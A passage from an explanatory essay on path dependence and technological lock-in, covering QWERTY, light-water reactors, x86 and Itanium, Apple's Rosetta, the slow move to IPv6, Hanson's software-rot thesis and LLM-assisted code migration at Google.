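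Liebowitz and Margolis were less successful against David's account of how QWERTY won. They showed that rivals competed hard in the 1880s and that typists using the Caligraph, which had a different keyboard, set speed records of their own. This refutes the popular story that one typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888 settled the outcome. But David explained QWERTY's win by training, and Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis argued that rival manufacturers could have offered lessons in the years when touch typing spread, but never showed that they did. Dvorak later met the obstacle David describes. Time reported that Remington, Royal and Underwood all built machines with his layout but were reluctant to put them on the general market because millions of typists had trained on QWERTY.

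### A good answer to a problem that went away

In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay examined the typewriter's mechanism to investigate whether the layout was an accident. The typebars in early Remingtons hung in a ring, and neighbouring bars were the ones likely to jam, which Kay confirmed by repeated trials on an 1896 Remington No. 7. The keyboard layout determined the order of the bars around the ring. With QWERTY, one stretch read QAZSXDCFVGBHNJMK, and hardly any English words contain two neighbours from that string side by side.

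Kay then counted how often such neighbours occur together in *A Tale of Two Cities*, and repeated the count for the other two layouts as if Remington had fitted them to the same mechanism.

| Layout | Neighbouring bars struck in succession | Words per occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | about 860 |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | about 27 |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | about 14 |

Nearly half of Dvorak's total comes from W and H, because their bars would have hung side by side and the pair is common in English, in words like "which" and "when". In the alphabetical layout, the worst pair was W and O. Sholes had to put some letters next to each other because there were 26 letters and only 44 bars, and Kay infers that he deliberately chose pairs that English rarely uses.

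The counts are convincing evidence that QWERTY avoids jams, but less convincing evidence that its inventors designed it to. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, went through about 600 letters and other papers of Sholes, his partner James Densmore and their associates and found only a few minor references to keyboard design. They interpret this silence as a sign that the inventors were guarding a trade secret, but the record would look the same if the inventors hadn't thought the layout worth discussing. They also found other arrangements that would have avoided jams about equally well, so following Kay's rule would not necessarily have led a designer to QWERTY.

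Around 1900, typewriters that struck the front of the paper, where the typist could see it, began to replace the old design. Bars on the new machines could still collide at the printing point, but keeping common letter pairs apart in the ring no longer mattered much. Galbraith and Kay put the useful life of Sholes's rule at about 25 years. On a fitness landscape where height measured freedom from jams, QWERTY stood on or near a peak. When the machines changed, height came to depend mainly on speed and comfort, but typists kept using QWERTY. A design can therefore be close to optimal when it is invented and mediocre later, without anyone having made a mistake. Kay's result corrects the idea that QWERTY was a blunder, but it leaves David's explanation of why it survived largely untouched, since David had himself said that Sholes arranged the keys to prevent clashes.

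QWERTY may also suit modern typists better than its reputation suggests. Galbraith and Kay found that, of the five most common three-letter sequences in English, four alternate between hands on QWERTY, and fewer do on Dvorak. On Dvorak, for example, the right hand types both the T and the H in "the". Five sequences are weak evidence, but they show that the ranking of the two layouts depends on what one measures.

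The difficulty of switching has changed as well. In November 1872 Densmore typed a letter on a machine with a newly altered keyboard and remarked that by the end of it he was already getting used to the change. Typists who looked at the keys had little to unlearn. Touch typists need something like 100 hours to switch. Computers have since removed most of the hardware cost, because anyone can change the layout in software, but few people do.

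### Lock-in in the laboratory

Because historical cases are so hard to interpret, some researchers have studied lock-in through experiments. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, had groups of people choose repeatedly between two platforms, one better and the other with a head start. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with the original software and describe how it works. Each market has four players, two of each type, who can be thought of as two buyers and two sellers. For the first five rounds, everyone must use the incumbent platform. For the next ten, each player chooses between the incumbent and a new platform without talking to the others. In one version, a player earns 9 points a round, after fees, if all four use the better platform and 7 if all four use the worse one. A player who switches alone earns 1.

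Staying put is a stable outcome in theory because nobody gains by moving first. But Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes Hossain and Morgan's summary that in sixty runs the players never got stuck on the inferior platform. They concluded that such traps are mainly a worry for theorists and seldom a problem in actual markets, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) records.

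Heggedal and Helland obtained the same result, but it did not hold when they changed one payoff. In the version above, they raised the amount earned by a seller who had both buyers to herself on the worse platform from 8 points to 19, and they made a similar change in a second version of the game. Standard theory predicts no effect in the first version, because everyone's best reply to any set of choices stays the same. Yet in the last set of rounds, in markets that had started on the inferior platform, the better platform's average share was 28%, compared with 95% under the original payoffs. Players didn't settle on the worse platform either. They changed their choices 27% of the time, compared with 4% under the original payoffs, so Heggedal and Helland don't count these failures as cases of QWERTY. The failures do show that a group's success in coordinating can depend on details that should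 not matter in theory.

The experiments apply only partly to real keyboards. They are good evidence against the idea that a head start is enough to trap people. But the four players could see from a payoff table which platform was better, and they could try again after a bad round. Typists in the 1890s were far more numerous and had no such table, and a wrong guess wasted months of training. Bozzo (2009) objected at the time that Hossain and Morgan had not reproduced the conditions of David's story. The biggest omission is probably the third condition, since no player had to learn a skill that would be worthless on the other platform.

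### The panda's thumb

Stephen Jay Gould's 1987 essay "The Panda's Thumb of Technology" compares QWERTY to the false thumb that pandas use to strip bamboo. The panda's true first digit was already committed to working alongside the other four, so evolution enlarged a wrist bone instead. Gould thought such makeshift organs were the best evidence of history, because an ideal design would look the same whatever route had led to it. Following David's account, he held that QWERTY got ahead through small early circumstances and stayed ahead because it was already established.

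The comparison works well as a point about evidence, because the middle row of the keyboard still contains DFGHJKL, a piece of Sholes's original alphabet with E and I taken out. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, likewise counts biological evolution as path dependent, because once one species splits into two, the split is irreversible.

The analogy between QWERTY and the panda's thumb fails when it comes to what prevents a better design. The panda's grip had to evolve from existing parts, through a series of animals that each survived. Dvorak could rearrange nearly all the letters at once, and three manufacturers built working machines with his layout. It failed later, when typists and offices had to decide whether to adopt it. The thumb is also an old part with a new function, whereas QWERTY has kept its function on a different machine,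 so a closer biological match would be a trait that suited an earlier climate. Unlike a panda, a determined typist can also abandon the old design on her own, by retraining.

### Mild second-degree path dependence

QWERTY would be a case of third-degree path dependence only if somebody had known of a better keyboard that was worth switching to. The Ideal layout was on sale in the 1890s, but no good test had shown it to be better, and Dvorak's layout did not appear until four decades later. Today an adult typist would need years to make up the time spent retraining. The best remaining argument for third-degree path dependence concerns children, who have nothing to unlearn. Schools could teach them another layout, but they would still encounter QWERTY on almost every shared machine, and nobody has properly measured how much they would gain.

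If Liebowitz and Margolis are right that QWERTY is about as good as any other layout, its survival is a harmless case of first-degree path dependence. If Norman's figure of 10% is closer to the truth, the case is second-degree. The choice was reasonable but turned out slightly worse than another layout would have been, and most people would now lose more by switching than they would gain. The second reading seems a little more likely, because Sholes was solving a problem that modern keyboards don't have.

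## The light-water reactor

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary water to carry heat out of the reactor and to slow the neutrons that keep it running. Engineers call it light water, to distinguish it from heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms weigh twice as much. In the 1950s several other designs looked about as good. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that light water was inferior to some of its rivals and won largely because the US Navy had already developed it for submarines. His argument builds on Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which luck alone can decide which one wins the market.

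### How a small lead closes a market

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) imagined two new technologies, A and B, that do the same job. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, take whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half lean towards A and half towards B.

Suppose the first kind of adopter values A at 10 and B at 8, and the second kind the reverse. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 1 to its value, because makers and users learn from experience. One possible run goes like this:

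| Arrival | Leans towards | Value of A | Value of B | Chooses | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 8 | 10 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 10 | 9 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 9 | 11 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | B | 9 | 12 | B | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | B | 9 | 13 | B | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | A | 11 | 12 | B | 1 | 5 |

The sixth adopter prefers A, but B's lead of three outweighs a preference worth two. Every later adopter also chooses B, adding to its lead. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would have persuaded the sixth adopter to choose A, but ten adopters later it would take more than 11. If the third, fourth and fifth adopters had preferred A, A would have taken the market instead. With these numbers, the market locks in after nine adopters on average, and each technology is equally likely to win.

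This does not happen when returns are constant, meaning that earlier adoptions add nothing to a technology's value. People who lean towards A then choose A however far behind it is. B's lead still goes up and down, like the difference between heads and tails in a long series of coin tosses, but it shrinks as a share of the total, so almost any order of arrival ends close to an even split. After 10,000 arrivals, a typical lead is about 100, which splits the market 50.5% to 49.5%.

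With increasing returns, the worse technology can win. Suppose each adoption of A adds 2 to its value, while each adoption of B still adds 1. One time in eight, the first three arrivals all lean towards B. B is then worth 11 to the next person who leans towards A, while A is worth only 10. Each person sensibly chooses the technology that is worth more to them at the time, so nobody ever adopts A. After 100 adoptions, B is worth 108 to someone who leans towards A, whereas A would have been worth 210 after the same number.

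A head start matters for the same reason. In the original version, where every adoption adds 1, giving A two adopters from some other market raises its chance of winning from one half to five sixths, and giving it three guarantees that it wins.

The model leaves out some things that matter in real markets, such as adopters who can wait and an owner of A who can sell it below cost to get it started. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, also pointed out that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption eventually run out.

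### The candidates in the 1950s

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Slow neutrons do this most readily, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam. The choice of moderator and coolant largely defines a reactor's design.

| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Main attraction | Main drawback |
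|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Compact and familiar | Water absorbs neutrons, so the uranium needs enriching |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Can run on natural uranium | Heavy water is only about one part in 5,000 of natural water |
| Gas-cooled | Graphite | Carbon dioxide or helium | High temperatures | Gas carries heat poorly |
| Fast breeder | None | Usually liquid sodium | Makes more fuel than it uses | Sodium reacts strongly with water |

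Nobody knew which of these designs would produce the cheapest electricity. Cowan cites Theodore Stern's 1954 review of American cost studies, which put boiling light water at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 6.5 and pressurised light water at 6.8. The most expensive design, with sodium coolant and a graphite moderator, came out at 10.3. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

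### From submarines to power stations

The navy, by contrast, needed a reactor small enough to fit in a submarine. Touran (2020), in *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, describes how the physicist Alvin Weinberg and his colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested using pressurised water. Neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the reactor could be smaller. Sailors also knew how to maintain water pumps and pipes.

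Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's programme, developed both a water-cooled and a sodium-cooled reactor. He at first preferred the sodium-cooled design because it was efficient and its pumps were silent. The water-cooled *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* followed, but its steam equipment leaked, and the navy later replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one.

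Light-water reactors reached the civilian market through a cancelled naval project. In December 1953, President Eisenhower promised peaceful uses of nuclear energy in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. Rofer (2015) explains in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* that adapting a naval reactor was the fastest way to keep the promise. The government had just stopped funding a reactor for an aircraft carrier, so Rickover's team turned that project into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear research, had wanted to do more research first but was overruled. The plant was running within four years of the start of construction, though Touran puts its capital cost at about ten times that of an equivalent fossil-fuelled plant.

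By the end of 1960, American shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships and were building 33 more. Westinghouse and General Electric, both navy contractors, had completed or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. General Electric had built the sodium-cooled reactor for *Seawolf*, but it chose to sell boiling-water reactors, a light-water type for which it could reuse most of the navy's work on fuel and materials. The naval program had given light-water reactors a head start in electricity generation, much as video games later gave graphics chips a head start in AI.

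The two companies then widened the lead by offering turnkey contracts, in which the builder fixes the price in advance and bears any extra cost. In 1963 General Electric promised power from its Oyster Creek plant at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% below what the AEC had quoted a year earlier. American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations between 1962 and 1965. European governments took these orders as a sign that light water worked, and American utilities took Europe's interest the same way. France eventually gave up the gas-cooled reactors it had developed and built a standard light-water design in bulk.

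Much of this confidence came before the evidence, as utilities were relying on what the makers expected to learn. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

How much the makers did learn is less clear. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second by another 4%. If those figures are right, most of the saving came early, and a rival willing to build a few plants could have caught up on construction costs. The rest of the head start probably came from trained staff, suppliers, relationships with regulators and the trust of customers.

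### Technologies of unknown merit

In Arthur's model, adopters know what each technology is worth to them. The buyers of early reactors didn't, and Cowan's 1987 doctoral thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, deals with this harder case. In his model, using a technology improves it and also reveals how good it is, so a rival that people seldom try stays undeveloped and its quality stays unknown.

Mathematicians call the underlying puzzle a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine whose arms pay out at different, unknown rates. The player wants to use the best arm but can find it only by spending money on the others.

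Suppose a country needs ten more reactors. The familiar type costs $100 million each. The first plant of a new type would cost $250 million, and later ones would be equally likely to cost $60 million or $140 million each. If they would cost $140 million, the country goes back to the familiar type. Building only the familiar type costs $1,000 million. Trying the new type costs $790 million if later plants cost $60 million and $1,150 million if the country has to go back. The average is $970 million, so the experiment is worthwhile.

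Now suppose that experience has brought the familiar type down to $85 million. Staying with it costs $850 million, while trying the new type costs about $900 million on average. A sensible planner therefore does not try the new type, and never learns whether it is better, even though there is still an even chance that it is.

The planner in Cowan's thesis controls every choice and tries to maximize total benefit over time. She does better on average than a free market, but one technology still takes the whole market, and it can be the inferior one. Cowan's simulations suggested that stronger learning leads to earlier lock-in and a higher chance that an inferior technology wins.

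This case is harder than the typewriter to reconcile with the claim that designers can escape evolution's traps. QWERTY persists partly because many people would have to switch together, a problem that a single chooser wouldn't have. Cowan's planner is a single chooser with foresight and a budget, and she can still settle on the worse technology because finding the better one costs too much. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, reach a related result for one user working alone. The bigger the technological leap, the more expertise the user loses, and the expected drop in productivity can prevent a switch to a better technology.

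The United States had something like Cowan's planner in the late 1960s. Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover's who directed reactor development at the AEC, put nearly all its resources into the sodium-cooled breeder. This was an attempt to move away from light water because experts expected uranium to run short. The breeder required a great deal of new engineering, and Touran reports that the programme's 1968 plan drew on four fast reactors and 44 sodium test facilities that contained no nuclear fuel. But prospectors found more uranium, costs rose, and the government cancelled the prototype planned for Clinch River, Tennessee, in the early 1980s.

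Shaw's decision also stopped work on the alternatives. At Oak Ridge, an 8-megawatt experimental reactor with molten salt as its fuel and coolant had run very well, and Weinberg's group had planned a larger one but never got to build it. As Cowan's model predicts, nobody can say whether molten-salt reactors would have made good power stations.

### Was light water the wrong choice?

Cowan's best evidence concerns heavy-water reactors, the type Canada developed as CANDU. Up to 1987, they had higher load factors on average than light-water reactors, meaning that they produced a larger share of the electricity they could have produced by always running at full power. Cowan warns that these averages don't account for differences in regulation. Light water looks much better when comparing countries rather than individual reactors, though still not as good as heavy water. Most heavy-water reactors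 can also refuel without shutting down, which raises their load factor but doesn't by itself make their electricity cheaper.

Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors started poorly but had a good record for reliability from the mid-1980s. A critic of light water can reasonably point out that a country would have misjudged them if it had gone by their first years.

Touran gives the opposite explanation, that light water succeeded because it performed well while its rivals struggled. The Yankee Rowe light-water plant in Massachusetts cost 23% less to build than forecast. Among the rivals, the Fermi 1 breeder near Detroit partly melted down, carbon deposits fouled the oil-like coolant of a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, and the sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, closed after its moderator cladding ruptured.

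But a reactor's performance also depends on how much it has been developed. Shippingport's owners kept repairing its leaking steam generators and faulty valves, whereas the teams on most of the cancelled projects believed they needed another five to ten years. The United States tested gas cooling especially poorly. Congress made the AEC build a test reactor, the contractors had never built one of that kind, and the AEC cancelled it in 1966 just before loading the fuel.

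Sodium, by contrast, had a fair chance. The navy backed it at the same time as water, and the AEC later gave it more support than any other reactor type. Large sodium-cooled plants in France and Japan also had disappointing records. So light water probably beat sodium on merit, at least with the materials of the time. It remains unclear whether light water was better than heavy water or gas, and the differences in performance don't look large.

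Safety is another reason to think the choice had drawbacks. A reactor suited to a submarine has a small core that produces a lot of heat and can melt if it loses its water. Rofer points out that Shaw cut research on this kind of accident, which later happened at Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and suggests that continued research might have prevented both. That is hard to establish, and it is partly a criticism of how the AEC managed light water rather than of the design.

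The evidence supports second-degree path dependence at most. Rickover's choice was sound for a submarine, and in 1954 nobody could have shown that another design would produce cheaper electricity. Heavy water is the strongest argument for third-degree path dependence, but by the time Canada had shown that it worked at scale, other countries had already made large investments in light water. If heavy water was no better overall, the case is only first-degree, and the navy's influence did little harm.

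### Other designs in 2026

The world has 415 operating power reactors, according to International Atomic Energy Agency figures reported by GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation. More than four fifths are light-water reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists eight construction starts dated between May and November 2026. Seven are light-water reactors, and the eighth is a 600-megawatt gas-cooled plant at Xuwei in China.

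The alternatives survive, however. India still builds heavy-water reactors, and its 500-megawatt sodium-cooled breeder achieved its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, more than two decades after construction began (Japan Atomic Industrial Forum [JAIF], 2026). Once it enters service, India and Russia will be the only countries running breeders commercially.

In November 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a construction permit for four of X-energy's gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Seadrift, Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that it was the first American construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. The Department of Energy's *Dow, X-energy Receive Construction Permit for Advanced Nuclear Project in Texas* (2026) confirms that the project has federal support.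 Under a programme that began in 2020, the department agreed to pay about half the cost of two demonstration plants, up to roughly $1.2 billion for X-energy's and $2 billion for a sodium-cooled plant that TerraPower is building in Wyoming.

Dow wants heat as well as electricity, which may be why a gas-cooled reactor has a chance there. An earlier American gas-cooled reactor, at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, was meant to make steam at about 540°C, while an experimental boiling-water reactor of the 1950s made it at about 250°C. In Arthur's model, a chemical plant that needs very hot steam is an adopter who values A at far more than 10, so it may choose A even when B is far ahead. But this is one site with a large subsidy. Young (2026) notes in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* that costs remain high even though permits are coming faster.

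Ordinary electricity customers still get their nuclear power mostly from light-water reactors. In September 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a construction permit for a BWRX-300 at the Clinch River site, where the AEC had planned to build its breeder (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). The BWRX-300 is a small boiling-water reactor, which is a type of light-water reactor.

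## Processors, internet addresses and old code that must keep working

A power company can replace a light-water reactor with a gas-cooled one, and its customers' appliances will work as before. Replacing one kind of processor with another is harder, because a program consists of instructions for a particular kind of processor and won't run on a different kind. People who own a lot of software therefore want backward compatibility, meaning that a new version still works with what they already have. This gives engineers a constraint much like evolution's, that each step must be worthwhile by itself. Every new chip has to sell, and few people will buy one that can't run last year's programs.

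### A stopgap from 1978

A processor's instruction set is the list of operations it can perform and the codes that stand for them. Most PCs use x86, which Intel began as a stopgap. In the mid-1970s the company was concentrating on an ambitious design that became the iAPX 432. That project kept falling behind schedule, so in 1976 the software engineer Stephen Morse began work on something simpler. According to The Chip Letter's *Trillion Dollar Stopgap*, one of Morse's few constraints was that programmers had to be able to convert code written for Intel's older 8-bit chips. So even the first x86 chip, the 8086 of 1978, had to accommodate an earlier design.

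The 8086 then benefited from luck. IBM was interested in Motorola's 68000 for its first personal computer, but the chip was behind IBM's schedule, so IBM used a cheaper version of the 8086. IBM hoped to sell 250,000 machines by 1986 and sold far more. The iAPX 432 finally appeared in 1981, ran slowly, and lasted five years. By then, according to All About Circuits, the software written for the stopgap 8086 had grown too fast for any replacement to justify breaking it.

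Intel widened x86 from 16 bits to 32 in 1985, and its rival AMD widened it to 64 in 2003. Both extensions kept the older programs running, so today's chips still contain the four main registers (small storage slots) that Morse defined. As Intel explains in a white paper, the chips also start in the state of the original 8086, and a series of small programs then steps them up to 64-bit operation. They also have two privilege levels that no modern software uses, and they support an obsolete way of handling interruptions from other devices.

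In a white paper, Intel proposed X86S, a version of the x86 processor architecture without most of the features kept for old software. Intel published a draft, asked other companies what it would break, and then dropped the plan. TechPowerUp reported the decision in December 2024.

It is hard to measure how much inherited design hampers a chip, since nobody sells the same chip with and without it, but there is a good measurement for one inherited rule. Suppose one core of an x86 chip writes new values to A and then B. Another core that sees the new B and then reads A will see the new A. On Arm chips, the kind in phones, the second core may see the new B but the old A unless the programmer adds a special instruction. This looser rule gives the chip more freedom to reorder its work. Apple's Arm-based chips can switch between the two rules, so Khayet and Morrison (2026), in *Arm Weak Memory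 Consistency on Apple Silicon*, ran 49 programs under both. The x86 rule slowed the programs by 4.2% on average. Seven programs accounted for much of that, and after small changes to the software the average slowdown fell to 1.9%.

They didn't measure energy use, and this is only one rule among many. But the result suggests that compatibility slows x86 less than one would expect from its untidy design. The main benefit Intel saw in X86S was also reduced complexity, which mostly saves engineers' time.

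### Intel's clean break

By the late 1990s x86 had a more serious problem. Its 32-bit addresses could label only about 4.3 billion bytes of memory (4 gigabytes), and large servers were starting to need more. Intel and Hewlett-Packard decided to start again with a new processor, Itanium, released in 2001. It relied on the compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into processor instructions, to work out in advance which instructions could run at the same time. AnandTech (2005) quotes Hewlett-Packard's prediction that this approach would "one day replace" the two existing families of processor, and a Wall Street Journal estimate that the chip cost several billion dollars to develop.

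Itanium could run old x86 programs, but a course project page at Stanford University (2005) put the speed at about an eighth of an equivalent x86 chip's. Some invented numbers show how bad that is. Suppose converted programs run one and a half times as fast on the new chip, which is generous. A job that took 60 minutes on the old machine would now take this long:

| Share of the work still on old programs | Old programs at one-eighth speed | Old programs at full speed |
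|---|---|---|
| 100% | 480 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 50% | 260 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 10% | 84 minutes | 42 minutes |
| None | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

In the middle column, the new chip is worse than the old one until a customer has converted more than 95% of the work, and most customers depend on other companies to do the converting. Every step in the right-hand column is an improvement.

AMD's 64-bit chips ran existing 32-bit programs unchanged, so customers could buy one immediately and convert their software later or never. Corbet (2023), in *The push to save Itanium*, recounts how AMD's design quickly took the market and forced Intel to adopt it. Intel might have released a chip like this first. Tom's Hardware's *Former Intel CPU engineer details how internal x86-64 efforts were suppressed* (2024) relays the recollection of Robert Colwell, once Intel's chief x86 architect, that the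 Pentium 4 contained a 64-bit version of x86. Managers who wanted to protect Itanium threatened to fire Colwell if he kept arguing for the feature, so the chip shipped with it disabled. Colwell was recalling this years later, but his account fits what happened.

Itanium's performance makes it doubtful that lock-in kept the market from adopting a better design. Corbet notes that early Itanium machines came nowhere near the promised speeds, and the Stanford page reports only marginal gains even on 64-bit code. The episode is therefore good evidence of the drawbacks of a clean break from an established design, but weak evidence that a better one was available.

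### How Apple's customers crossed the valley

Apple has changed the Macintosh's instruction set three times: from Motorola's 68000 family to PowerPC in 1994, to Intel's x86 in 2006, and to its own Arm-based chips in 2020. Each time it supplied software that let the new machines run the old programs. The current version is Rosetta 2. Apple describes its workings in a security guide, and Apple's *About the Rosetta translation environment* adds the view from a developer's side. In outline:

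1. The user opens a program. If the file contains Arm instructions, the Mac runs those.
2. If it contains only Intel instructions, the Mac starts Rosetta, which checks for a translation that it made and stored earlier.
3. If there is one, the Mac runs it. Otherwise Rosetta translates the instructions while the program is running.
4. Meanwhile the chip follows the x86 rule about the order of writes, so the translated program doesn't trip over Arm's looser one.

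A traditional emulator imitates the old processor instruction by instruction, which is usually very slow. Rosetta can do much of the translation before a program runs and reuse the result. The Eclectic Light Company's *Rosetta 2* (2022) reports that translated programs mostly run about as fast as on an equivalent Intel Mac, and sometimes faster. Apple's customers therefore belong in the right-hand column of the table. They could buy the new machine before developers had converted any programs, and developers could then convert them one at a time.

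Rosetta can't translate add-ons that run inside the core of the operating system, or programs that simulate a whole Intel PC. A program also can't mix translated and native code, so someone who uses one old plug-in has to run the entire program in translation.

Apple is now phasing out Rosetta, the software that lets Macs with Apple's own chips run programs written for Intel chips. MacRumors' *macOS 27 Golden Gate Is the Last to Support Intel Apps* (2026) reports that this year's system is the first to run only on Apple's chips and the last with full Rosetta support. After that, Apple will keep only part of Rosetta, for old games that nobody maintains. The whole move from Intel to Apple's chips will have taken about seven years.

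Few companies could copy this. Apple designs the chip, the operating system and the computer, so it can decide almost alone to change all three. It could also build an x86 rule into an Arm chip to make the translator faster.

### Internet addresses, where nobody is in charge

The internet has had one switch of that kind. Its forerunner, the ARPANET, used 8-bit addresses, enough for 256 machines. On 1 January 1983 its operators shut down every machine and restarted it with a new protocol, now called IPv4, whose 32-bit addresses allow about 4.3 billion. By 1990 engineers could see that this wouldn't be enough either. In 1994 they settled on a successor, IPv6, which has 128-bit addresses, and they published its first full specification in 1998.

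An IPv4 packet has 32 bits of space for the sender's address and 32 for the receiver's, so a 128-bit IPv6 address doesn't fit. A machine with only an IPv6 address therefore can't exchange packets directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Huston (2026) explains in *IPv6* that anyone who adopts IPv6 still needs IPv4 to reach everybody else, so all networks have to run both protocols, an arrangement called dual stack, before any of them can safely drop IPv4. Early adopters pay for two systems and gain little, because IPv6 is no faster or more secure.

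There was also an easier option. With network address translation (NAT), many devices share one public address. Suppose two laptops in a house ask for the same web page. The router sends both requests from its own address, but labels one with port number 50,001 and the other with 50,002. When the replies come back, it uses the labels to pass each to the right laptop. A port number has 16 bits, so one address can serve a great many conversations at once. By the estimate in APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), about seven devices now share each IPv4 address on average. (APNIC is the body that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.)

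A network operator can install NAT without anyone else's cooperation, whereas IPv6 is useful only if other networks and websites have it too. NAT, a tweak to the existing system, has worked well enough to remove most of the urgency of moving to IPv6. Programs that need a direct connection between two homes have to work around NAT, but that extra work falls largely on software developers, not on the operators who decide whether to adopt IPv6.

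Networks are nonetheless moving from IPv4 to IPv6. IPv6 use rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that 50.1% of Google's users reached it over IPv6 on 28 March 2026, the first time the figure had passed half. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure of 42%, because APNIC weights each country by its estimated number of internet users. Use varies widely by country, with 73% in France and 10% in Spain. Newer networks with less invested in IPv4, such as India's Reliance Jio, have often found it cheaper to start with IPv6. In 2024 APNIC extended the recent trend in a straight line and estimated that the transition would finish in late 2045, though the trend may not continue at that rate.

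The slow move to IPv6 is the closest case so far to third-degree path dependence. Engineers knew about the problem, agreed on a replacement and built it into every major operating system, yet about half of users still don't have it. But the loss from waiting is modest as long as NAT works, and an economist like Liebowitz or Margolis could reasonably argue that network operators have been sensible to wait.

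### Why old programs stiffen, and whether minds do

Old software has to stay compatible with the outside world, but it is also hard to change because its own parts can interfere with each other. A program with ten parts has 45 pairs that might interfere, and one with a thousand has 499,500. Good programmers keep most of those pairs separate, but each hurried fix can connect two more parts, and the people who remember why eventually leave. Other people also build on whatever the program happens to do, including its mistakes, so even a correction can break what they built.

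Corbet remarks that adding code to Linux, the free operating system, is much easier than removing it. Its support for the Itanium chip, added in 2000, is an example. By 2023 hardly anyone was using the chip, and a Linux developer, Ard Biesheuvel, complained that the code was getting in the way of his work and that he couldn't reasonably ask people to test changes on machines they didn't have. The developers removed it later that year, though a few hobbyists protested.

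The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is an example of a general pattern. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposes that systems which adapt to one setting tend to become fragile and harder to adapt to another. He divides any system, not only neural networks, into content, which people can change without disturbing the rest, and architecture, which they can't. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change, until starting again is easier.

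Hanson applies this to minds. People tend to lose quickness with new problems as they age while keeping what they know, and he interprets this as the mind's content becoming rigidly fitted to its architecture. His book *The Age of Em* imagines "ems", human minds scanned and run on computers. An em has no ageing body, yet Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that after roughly a century of experience it would be too fragile to compete with younger ems and would have to retire. For the same reason, he doubts in another Overcoming Bias post that a superintelligent AI could keep improving itself indefinitely. His one exception is generalist species, which seem to stay adaptable over millions of years, perhaps through continual, large evolutionary sacrifices.

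In *Would an artificial intelligence "grow old"?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disputes that updates make software decrepit, because he thinks the most heavily updated programs are the most robust. His example is Linux, which began as a way to run Unix on one kind of PC and now runs phones and much of the internet. It had over 20 million lines of code from more than 14,000 programmers, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original. He attributes this robustness to modularity. When the sound fails, for example, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines that deal with sound.

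Hanson replied that such programs last because their core architecture still suits the job, and that people do start over when it doesn't. This is a fair answer about software, but it narrows the claim. On this view, a system becomes rigid when the world changes in a way its core can't accommodate, not through use alone. Nobody can say in advance how often that would happen to a mind.

The evidence from human minds is weaker still, because old people's brains have also aged. Lemire points out that neurons die, hormones decline and tissue becomes inflamed, none of which would happen to a program. A commenter on Overcoming Bias added that muscle and liver cells also deteriorate with age, though their tasks never change. Separating the effects of learning from those of ageing would require a mind that had learned for a century in a body that didn't age, and none exists. Hanson was still making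 the case about large programs in Fame's *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), and it is stronger for programs than for minds, where it remains an analogy. A digital mind that did become inflexible could also go back to an earlier saved copy, though it would lose whatever it had learned since.

### When rewriting becomes cheap

All of this assumes that rewriting old code is expensive, and AI has begun to change that. Some of the best measurements come from Google, which sells such models but here used them on its own programs. In *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (2025), Ziftci, Nikolov and colleagues describe a year in which three developers carried out 39 migrations, many of them to widen identification numbers from 32 bits to 64. A language model wrote 69% of the 93,574 edits. The developers estimated, without a controlled comparison, that the work took half as long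 as earlier migrations by hand. Today's models are much better, so the saving is probably larger now.

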